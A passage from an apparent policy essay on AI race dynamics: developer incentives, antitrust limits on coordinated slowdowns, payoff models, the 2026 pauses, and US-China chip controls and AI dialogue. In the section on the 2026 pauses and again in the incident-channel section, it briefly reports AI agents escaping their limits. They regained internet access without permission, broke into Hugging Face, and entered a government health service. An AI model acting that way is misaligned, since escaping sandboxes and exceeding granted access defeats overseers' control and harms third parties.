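OpenAI said in 2024 that investors putting in very large sums wanted conventional shares. The same need for capital makes it hard for any developer to promise restraint. Investors pay for data centers years before the revenue arrives because they expect the company to be among the leaders, and a company that announced it might stop competing would be a worse investment.

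Leading also brings commercial advantages that may last. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, write that the first company can protect its methods with patents or secrecy, win customers who later find it costly to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. They add that these advantages aren't certain, since latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. Developers have mostly behaved as if being first matters. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between those two companies.

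### Competition law

Competition law may prevent companies from slowing down together even if they want to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to improve products more slowly resembles a cartel's limit on output. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, and judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harm to competition. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that uncertainty about the law may deter companies even from joint testing and shared safety research. An article in Lawfare proposes that the government promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

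Antitrust law became a practical problem for AI developers in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and asking the government to mediate or at least permit cooperation on safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him within days. The company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then revealed that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026), Lehane thought existing law allowed this, just as it lets airlines share safety information. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of any antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the idea "a cartel by another name."

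On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs relied on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. They did not claim that the safety concerns were fake, and they cited Amodei's request for a legal waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Such an agreement would need a higher authority to enforce it. Companies have one, unlike states, but it may punish them for making the agreement.

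Developers have also failed to cooperate on matters other than slowing down. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies negotiated a deal to test each other's models, which reached the contract stage and then collapsed.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make a company more willing to develop AI responsibly if its rivals do the same. The earlier stag hunt shows how these conditions compare. Its payoffs were 6 for joint restraint, 5 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for being left behind, so restraint was the better choice only if each side was more than 50 percent sure that the other would also show restraint. The last column gives the change that would lower this threshold to 33 percent.

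| Condition | Meaning | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Each expects the other to cooperate | None, because trust is the confidence itself |
| **Shared upside** | Both gain a lot from cooperating | Joint restraint rises from 6 to 7 |
| **Low exposure** | A company loses little if its rival cheats | Being left behind rises from 0 to 0.5 |
| **Low advantage** | Cheating brings little extra gain | Racing alone falls from 5 to 4 |
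| **Shared downside** | Both lose a lot if neither cooperates | Joint racing falls from 1 to 0.5 |

Shared gains are only one of the five factors, and with these numbers, protecting a company from betrayal achieves as much with half the change. If OpenAI's promise had been believable, it would have given this protection to a careful rival that was ahead, because the rival would no longer have had to fear OpenAI overtaking it.

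Askell and colleagues also point out that cooperation may raise the total benefit while leaving one company worse off. The company that gains can then pay the other to take part. They count an "unwarranted" focus on relative gains among the misconceptions that hinder cooperation. But in a market where customers and researchers move to the leader, a company may have good reason to worry about a rival's progress.

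Examples from other industries suggest that voluntary commitments work better with outside enforcement. American nuclear power companies inspect one another through an industry body, backed by a government regulator that can impose real penalties. Most observers consider the industry body a success. The chemical industry's program had no such backing and did less well.

### Rewards and penalties among developers

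*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a population of developers that imitate whichever strategy earns the most. Safe teams pay for precautions, while unsafe teams move faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned. The first team to reach the goal wins a large prize, and teams that arrive together share it.

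Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and have a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the prize is so large that other income hardly matters, the average payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is safe** | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Team is unsafe** | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones, but an unsafe team beats a safe one to the whole prize, so unsafe development spreads. At this speed, private and common interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, developers choose safety on their own, and below it the group as a whole does better by taking the risk. Copying a rival's last move, which supports cooperation in many repeated games, makes no difference here.

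Han and colleagues then let safe teams slow down unsafe rivals, though doing so also slows the safe teams. Safe teams might do this by reporting misconduct or refusing to share research. If they could stop an unsafe rival completely, safety would have the advantage throughout the 33 to 78 percent range, even if the safe teams had to stop too.

A safe team can reward other safe teams by helping them go faster, much as OpenAI once promised to assist a careful rival. If a team could give up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to another's, rewarding teams would have the advantage over unsafe ones once the chance of disaster passed 44 percent, instead of the usual 78 percent. But safe teams that accept help without giving any always do better than those that give it, so few teams keep offering rewards.

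In Han and colleagues' model, penalties worked under a wider range of conditions than rewards, but they could also suppress useful risk-taking when the danger was low. Han and colleagues prefer rewards while the risk is unknown and penalties once it is clearly high. The model makes rewards look better than they would be for AGI, because a disaster in the model hurts only the team that caused it. If everyone would suffer, society could tolerate much less risk, and overly strict penalties would be a smaller worry.

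### The pauses of 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company that stops alone has no protection if its rivals continue, a risk that Askell and colleagues describe. By June, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic was discussing a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify.

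OpenAI has twice paused some of its work on its own, both times after its systems escaped their limits. In July its AI agents regained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign to hold OpenAI to its nonprofit duties. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During this second pause Altman addressed the UN Security Council, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026).

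OpenAI paused both times because of danger, as most of the formal race models would predict, and because it faced possible harm to itself, such as lawsuits and lost trust. Neither pause involved a payment from a rival or a promise of future profits. The pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, so they show that a leading company can withstand a short stop, but not that it would accept losing its lead.

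On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay of at least six weeks before it starts training its next model, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The same day, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase. Both companies were again responding to danger, and neither offered to share its gains with the other.

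### Cross-ownership and pooled profits

If rival developers owned part of each other, each would gain something when the other won. The earlier example from the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues gives an idea of how much ownership would be needed. In that example, the prizes are 100 and 20, the danger lowers each side's payoff by 15, and the temptation to accelerate is 30 percent of the gap between winning and losing.

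| Arrangement | Gap between winning and losing | Temptation to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 80 | 24 |
| Winner gives 10% to the public | 70 | 21 |
| Each owns 14% of the other | 58 | 17 |
| Each owns 25% of the other | 40 | 12 |
| Equal division of all profits | 0 | 0 |

Restraint becomes stable once each company owns about 19 percent of the other. A donation to the public has much less effect.

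Some cross-ownership already exists. Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, without voting rights, and the two companies have kept competing. A one-way stake would lower Google's temptation in this example to about 21 and leave Anthropic's at 24. Managers may also care more about their own company's success than about the value of its shares in another.

Larger stakes would run into competition law again, and for good reason. Companies that share all their profits have less incentive to race recklessly, but also less incentive to cut prices or improve their products. A pool would also have to include every serious competitor, or its members would race the outsiders together. A full merger would go furthest. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), says Altman raised the possibility in October of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google becoming one company.

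### Why a company's promise doesn't bind its government

A company's promise to share its profits depends on its government, which can tax those profits and restrict where the money goes. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a Windfall Clause could release a company from its obligation if the clause and taxes together became too heavy a burden. The US government could then cancel a donation to the rest of the world by raising taxes at home. Even if it allowed the donation, $488 billion would be only about $50 per person for the roughly 10 billion people expected to be alive in 2060.

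Governments want more from AI than profits. A Chinese citizen might receive a check from an American developer while the American armed forces used that developer's best models. In its November 2026 proposal for limits, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI acknowledged that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems. If American developers merged or pooled their research, they might compete less with each other but help the United States compete harder with China.

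OpenAI's old Charter promise to assist a careful rival had no exception for foreign projects. But American export controls could have stopped OpenAI from sending chips or technology to a Chinese rival.

Developers have increasingly turned to governments to share the gains from AI. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed capital accounts, wage insurance and a larger social safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These would help people who lose work to AI, but they would give a rival state no reason to slow down. The next month, OpenAI's Sam Altman made a more international proposal for an American-led body that would make AI available to countries and companies that joined and followed its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). OpenAI could supply the models,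 but only the US government could decide whether China might join.

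## The United States and China: chip controls and AI talks, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022 the US government has used export controls to slow China's progress in AI, giving up billions of dollars in chip sales to do so. China has in turn declined to buy some of the chips it could have bought. The two governments have also talked occasionally about the dangers of AI, and in 2026 they agreed on a few modest measures. Their conduct is the most direct evidence of whether shared gains from AI can moderate their rivalry.

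### As large a lead as possible

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies, including advanced chips. Staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, he said. Three weeks later the Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips, or the equipment for making them, without a license, which it would rarely grant.

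This is a relative-gains aim in plain terms, because a government can also enlarge its lead by slowing its rival.

Biden's officials justified the chip controls by saying China would use the chips to design weapons, plan military operations faster and watch its own citizens. The military concern fits Powell's account, in which a state worries about a rival's gains because the rival could turn them into military force. The officials also promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies and normal trade in everything else. The two countries still traded about $580 billion in goods in 2024.

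The 2022 export controls had gaps. They limited both a chip's calculating speed and the speed of its connections to other chips, so the American chip designer Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the H800 chip. DeepSeek used H800s to train the models that alarmed Washington in January 2025. By then the Commerce Department had banned sales of the H800 to China, and Nvidia had replaced it with the H20, which is poor at training models but good at running finished ones.

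### Chips for a share of the revenue

President Trump's administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such chip sales to China. In December, Trump offered to allow sales of the H200, about six times as fast as the H20, if the government received 25 percent of the revenue.

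The payment divides the gains between Nvidia and the US Treasury, not between the United States and China. Suppose a batch of chips sells for $10 billion and brings Nvidia a profit of $6 billion. If the Treasury takes $2.5 billion, the United States as a whole still gains $6 billion, and China still gets the same computing power. Only a higher price would change how the two countries split the gains. The payment did give the US government a financial interest in the trade, since it now earned money from sales that it had banned on security grounds.

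Commerce's January 2026 rule addressed relative gains through a different condition, which let China buy at most half as many of each chip as American customers did. Even under this cap, the American lead could shrink as a ratio. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters and China had 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1. If the two started with 75 and 15 units, and American companies added 40 while Chinese companies added 20, the gap would grow from 60 units to 80, but the ratio would fall to about 3.3 to 1. Whether the sale hurts the United States depends on whether the gap or the ratio matters in a conflict, and for military power it is usually the ratio.

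In July 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave another reason for selling, which was that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack." Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei.

Lutnick's remarks gave China good reason to look for another supplier. Two weeks later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that could track or disable it. Nvidia said it did not, but American lawmakers had proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. The episode is a bad sign for plans to enforce AI agreements through hardware, because Beijing treated a tracking device as a security threat before anyone had built it.

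The H200 has hardly sold better. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was still the most advanced chip China could license, and described a "paucity of orders" as Chinese companies tried to build their own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought those companies were probably many years behind. China was therefore turning down better chips than its own companies could make. Copeland's theory of trade expectations predicts that a buyer will do this if it expects its supplier to cut it off. Protecting a young industry from foreign competition would also explain China's choice, and Beijing probably had both motives.

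### Remote access and the defense bill

Chinese developers could use Nvidia's chips without importing them by renting time on chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, Commerce moved to restrict this with a new rule. It requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen.

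Congress may go further. In early December it was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defense bill, and the Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval. A year earlier, Congress had dropped from that year's bill a proposal to give American buyers first claim on scarce chips.

The controls have tightened unevenly. Trump reopened a trade that Biden had closed, then let his officials close another route. Grieco's *k*, which measures how much a government minds its rival gaining more, seems to differ between presidents and even between departments. Bessent had spoken of differences between Treasury and Commerce over chip restrictions, though in November he played them down.

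### What each side gave up

Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13 percent of its revenue. The H20 ban that April forced it to write off $4.5 billion and forgo about $10.5 billion in sales over two quarters. In August, Huang estimated that China would be a $50 billion market that year if Nvidia were free to sell competitive products there.

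Fifty billion dollars is less than 0.2 percent of what the American economy produces in a year, and the true loss was smaller because Nvidia had more orders than it could fill and could sell most of the chips it kept from China to other customers. In 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that successive export controls aimed at China had wiped about $130 billion from the market value of the American companies that supplied the affected Chinese customers. That is a serious loss for shareholders, but a small one for a government that thinks a decisive strategic advantage is at stake.

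The harm to China is harder to measure in money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on chips. In June 2025 a senior American export official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Unnamed sources told The Business Times (November 2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centers.

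Yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones, a much smaller gap than Bessent sees in chips. Rented computing power explains some of the difference between the two gaps, and better algorithms probably explain some more. American officials also blame distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to Fudan University, a White House memorandum issued before the Beijing summit in May 2026 accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American systems this way.

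These estimates leave out the largest possible loss. If AI brings growth on anything like the scale Drexler imagines, slowing China's AI also delays the medicines and discoveries that Chinese researchers would have shared with everyone else. No official on either side appears to have estimated this loss.

### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments first agreed to discuss AI in November 2023, when Biden met Xi near San Francisco. Their teams met in Geneva the following May, and the talks went badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* blames a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted from AI risks toward politics and trade. Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

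Trump and Xi revived the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. One reason former American officials gave for holding the talks was that they thought Washington would gain valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That gives China a reason to say little, and the Soviet Union suspected the Baruch Plan of the same purpose.

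The first session took place in September, during trade consultations in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced it in two sentences. On 24 September, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits" and that the next exchange would be held by November.

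The Trump administration calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, so his administration calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. The dialogue therefore covers existing AI as well as systems that would far exceed people.

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But neither government has said publicly who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*,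 2026).

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training exercise. OpenAI reported no sign that the model had reached any patient's records, and Australia is a US ally. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, the Chinese government would have had to decide quickly whether to believe that nobody in the US government had ordered the intrusion.

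### The November exchange and the meeting in Shenzhen

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet, and the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. In November Bessent said the Americans wanted to discuss, among other things, checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. There was still no date on 17 November, though a week later a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the next session as due that month. By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that a separate session had taken place.

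Trump and Xi themselves discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Korean reporters had assumed in September that this meeting was the exchange the White House meant. If they were right, the exchange mainly produced an understanding on military AI. Bessent said on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved.

The Chinese account is vaguer and does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control." Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

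Even under Bessent's version of the commitment, neither country would give up much, because generals in both already want to decide for themselves when to start a war. A commander could approve an AI-written plan in seconds, and the wording covers only "major" operations. The commitment is still broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of 5 December, tariffs were the main unfinished business for that meeting.

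### Danger, trade and shared gains

Most of the 2026 agreements either respond to a danger that both countries face or cover ordinary trade.

| What they agreed | Where | Main motive |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Beijing and Washington | Shared danger, with benefits mentioned |
| A channel for warnings about AI incidents | Washington | Shared danger |
| Human involvement in major military operations (American account) | Shenzhen | Shared danger |
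| A memorandum on communication between the two militaries in a crisis | Washington | Shared danger, not specific to AI |
| Lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction | Washington | Ordinary trade |
| Chinese imports of at least 10 million tons of American coal in 2027 and again in 2028 | Washington | Ordinary trade |
| A two-month extension of the tariff truce | Washington | Ordinary trade |
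| Boards to manage trade and investment | Beijing | Ordinary trade |
| Further work on American shortages of rare earths | Washington | Ordinary trade, under pressure |

The two sides also reported progress against fentanyl and said that no country should charge tolls on international waterways. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), most of the goods that will face lower tariffs are things like farm products and holiday decorations.

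Nothing in the table shares the gains from AI. The word "benefits" in the description of the dialogue comes closest, but no fund, joint project or promise of access has followed. The sale of H200s would be a shared gain, since Nvidia would earn money and Chinese companies would get computing power. But Washington offered the chips unilaterally, can withdraw the offer at any time, and has not asked for any restraint in AI development in return.

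The negotiators also kept AI separate from the trade deals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the Board of Trade seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which would exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls. This separation is sensible if the aim is to keep disputes over chips from holding up sales of goods such as soybeans, but it also means that neither side can easily offer a concession on chips in exchange for a promise about AI safety.

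The two countries do bargain over strategic goods when one of them is hurting, as they have over rare earths. China restricted exports of these metals in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and American manufacturers ran short. Washington has been negotiating to restore supplies ever since. It took the issue seriously because China could withhold the metals. Shared gains from trade often work this way between rivals.

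### China's proposals for cooperation

Chinese officials talk about sharing AI's benefits far more than American ones do. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She replied that AI was the common wealth of all humanity, and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive groups (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). In September her colleague Guo Jiakun called talks with the United States an important way to help AI benefit people widely, and insisted on a central role for the United Nations (Xinhua 2026, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*).

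Some actions have backed up the talk of shared gains. In 2024 China supported an American UN resolution on safe AI, and a few months later the United States supported a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. Chinese developers also spread AI's benefits by releasing open-weight models.

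These proposals also serve China's interests. China is behind in chips, so it would gain from a rule against withholding technology, though it does not apply that rule to its own rare earths. Its partnerships may also win it support in places where the United States wants support too. But Atoms for Peace also served American interests, and the countries that received reactors were still able to use them.

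China's offers, like those made under Atoms for Peace, go mainly to third countries. Beijing has not publicly offered to hold back its own AI in return for American chips or a share of American profits, and Washington has not proposed such a bargain either. Caution may partly explain this. Tsinghua University complains that China has yet to set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape most of it.

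### The best case for the controls

A bigger lead could make AI development safer. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' race model, chip controls that doubled the leader's advantage would cut the chance of disaster from 70 to 40 percent. Computing power is also the easiest part of AI to control, since a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries make the best chips and the machines that produce them. The controls cost the American economy little, by the figures above.

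Supporters of the controls also doubt that China would give anything lasting in return for lifting them. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* warned against trading lasting American strategic advantages for temporary diplomatic gains. This worry is reasonable even for someone who wants the talks to succeed, because the United States cannot take back chips it has sold if China breaks its promises.

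The safety argument for chip controls holds only if the leading country uses its lead to make AI safer, and there is little sign of that in American policy. Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is beating China. Bessent described the American lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. If the United States uses all the time it gains to develop AI faster, the controls will increase its lead over China but won't reduce the danger.

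*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues the opposite, that China's progress is a reason to race less. It uses the example of a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race, because each has a real chance of dying.

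They also answer the objection that a lead in AI may bring increasing returns. If a 5 percent lead brings an extra 5 percent of world output and a 10 percent lead brings 20 percent, the second five points are worth three times as much as the first. This gives a country that is already far ahead a stronger incentive to extend its lead. But two countries that are level gain the least from each extra effort, and each can expect the other to match it.

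Evenly matched rivals most want a truce, but in race models they also cut the most corners without one. Whether chip controls make the world safer therefore depends on whether a truce is available. If one is, controls that put the United States ahead waste the period when both sides most want it. If not, a clear American lead may be safer than a tie. The record since 2022 shows no serious attempt to find out whether a truce is available.

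### Whether the controls and the talks conflict

Bessent sees no conflict, saying that keeping a human involved in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". He is right about measures of that kind. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 while the United States and its allies were still keeping advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. A warning about a runaway AI system helps both countries without giving either an advantage.

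The best argument for the talks is that they require almost nothing of either government and could prevent a war that neither wants. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take as their model an existing agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, logogram proposes a voluntary channel that imposes no enforceable commitments and gives neither side an advantage over the other. Such a channel avoids the problem of relative gains because the two sides have nothing to divide.

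The chip controls conflict with more ambitious cooperation, such as checking each other's models before release. These checks would require each side to reveal something about how capable its models are. The controls give both sides a reason not to, because evidence of Chinese progress strengthens the case in Washington for tighter limits. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, but warns that distrust could hold up even that.

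An agreement to slow down would be harder still. China would want something in return, and relief from chip controls is the most obvious thing the United States could offer, but there is currently no forum in which to offer it. China also has reason to question the value of such an offer, since the United States banned sales of the H20 chip and then allowed them again three months later. To the extent that the controls work, they also make the odds of the race more lopsided, which in Moorhouse's example shrinks the surplus that a deal could divide.

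The two policies could support each other if Washington treated the controls as something to trade. For instance, it could restore access to some rented computing power for as long as China allowed outsiders to verify safety tests at its leading developers. Rented computing power would suit this purpose because the United States could withdraw it. The November rule has created the licenses that such a bargain would need, but so far Washington has only refused them.
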